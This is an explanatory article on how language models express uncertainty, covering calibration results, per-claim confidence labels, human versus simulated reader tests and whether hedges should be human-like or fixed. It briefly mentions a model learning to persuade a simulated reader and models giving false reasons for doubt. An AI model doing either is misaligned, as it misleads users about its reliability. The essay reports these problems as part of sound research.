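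On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the method reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.25 to 0.04. However, substituting phrases doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so it can't improve discrimination. The models were also better calibrated with phrases and curves from GPT-4o than with curves from a survey of people. That advantage applies to readers who interpret the phrases as GPT-4o does, which human users may not.

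The correction also has to be specific to each model. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) had language models solve mazes together by exchanging probabilities. Success rates at least doubled after four rounds when each model's probabilities were first corrected for its own miscalibration.

### Where the doubt lies, and why

Band and colleagues' model labeled its confidence claim by claim, so the reader of a long answer can see which claims to check. In a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, it gave 75% confidence to the claim that he worked for teams like Ferrari and McLaren and 50% to the claim that he designed cars for several others, and it labeled his birthplace as uncertain. Across 500 biographies, a simulated reader's calibration error for single claims was 0.27, compared with 0.60 for the version that stated no confidence. The improvement is large, but 0.27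 is still more than twice the error on trivia.

The reason for the doubt affects what the user should do next. If a model's sources disagree, the user can read them, and if the model has learned a fact only weakly, a quick search may settle it. But a false reason, like those GPT-3.5 gave in Steyvers and colleagues' study, is worse than none. Ulmer and colleagues want models to explain their uncertainty but acknowledge that researchers still struggle to explain even models' ordinary predictions. Until those explanations improve, developers might limit a model to reasons they can verify, such as a search that returned conflicting pages.

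### Tests on people

Simulated readers make training affordable, but they don't reliably predict what people will do. People's confidence ratings for Band and colleagues' final model had a correlation of only 0.63 with Claude's, even after the researchers removed the workers who agreed least with Claude. Pairs of human readers agreed much better (0.89), though on a small sample. After LACIE training, the simulated listener accepted 55% of Mistral's correct answers, down from 76%, while people accepted about as many as before.

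A model trained against a simulated reader can also learn whatever persuades that reader. The final test should therefore use people who don't know the answers and include right and wrong answers in realistic proportions. It should count "I don't know" replies separately, because they prevent errors without requiring the user to interpret a hedge. None of the experiments on either method met all of these conditions.

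### Human-like doubt or a fixed scale?

Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should express uncertainty as people do, which they call anthropomimetic uncertainty. In their review of 53 publications on verbalized uncertainty, 61% of the methods used numbers, while only 19% worked hedges naturally into the answer. They want models to use expressions consistently, adapt them to the user, and choose between words and numbers to suit the situation. They think vague words can be an advantage because a model can rarely estimate its exact chance of being right, and a percentage would suggest that it can. They do not want models to seem more human, but they expect users to treat chatbots somewhat like people anyway.

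On a fixed scale, "likely" always means the same range of probabilities, so researchers and developers can check how often "likely" answers are right, and users can apply what they learn about the word on one topic to the next. But people tend to ignore official definitions and keep using their own unless the number appears next to the word.

People's hedging habits are only partly worth copying. Individuals use a fairly stable vocabulary, which is worth imitating. But they also hedge for social reasons such as politeness, which weakens the link between a hedge and the chance of an error. Ulmer and colleagues also favor consistency, since they consider it a fault that models already change their hedging with the social setting.

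Personalizing hedges can conflict with calibration. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people differ in how much risk they tolerate, so the same hedge leads them to act differently. But a cautious user and a bold one should be told the same probability and decide for themselves how much risk to accept. If the model hedges more for the cautious user, its words no longer report its confidence, and a friend who reads a screenshot of the answer will misinterpret them. Adapting to how a person interprets "likely" is easier to defend because it corrects a stable misreading. However, it would require data on how that person responds to many hedged answers, whereas adding a probability in brackets corrects much of the same misreading for everyone.

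A model could use the same uncertainty scale for every user and adapt the rest of its answer. A patient and a pharmacist who asked about the same drug interaction would get different explanations but the same estimate, "likely (about 75%)". Each language would still need its own scale, since Rathi and colleagues found that the same bilingual people relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English.
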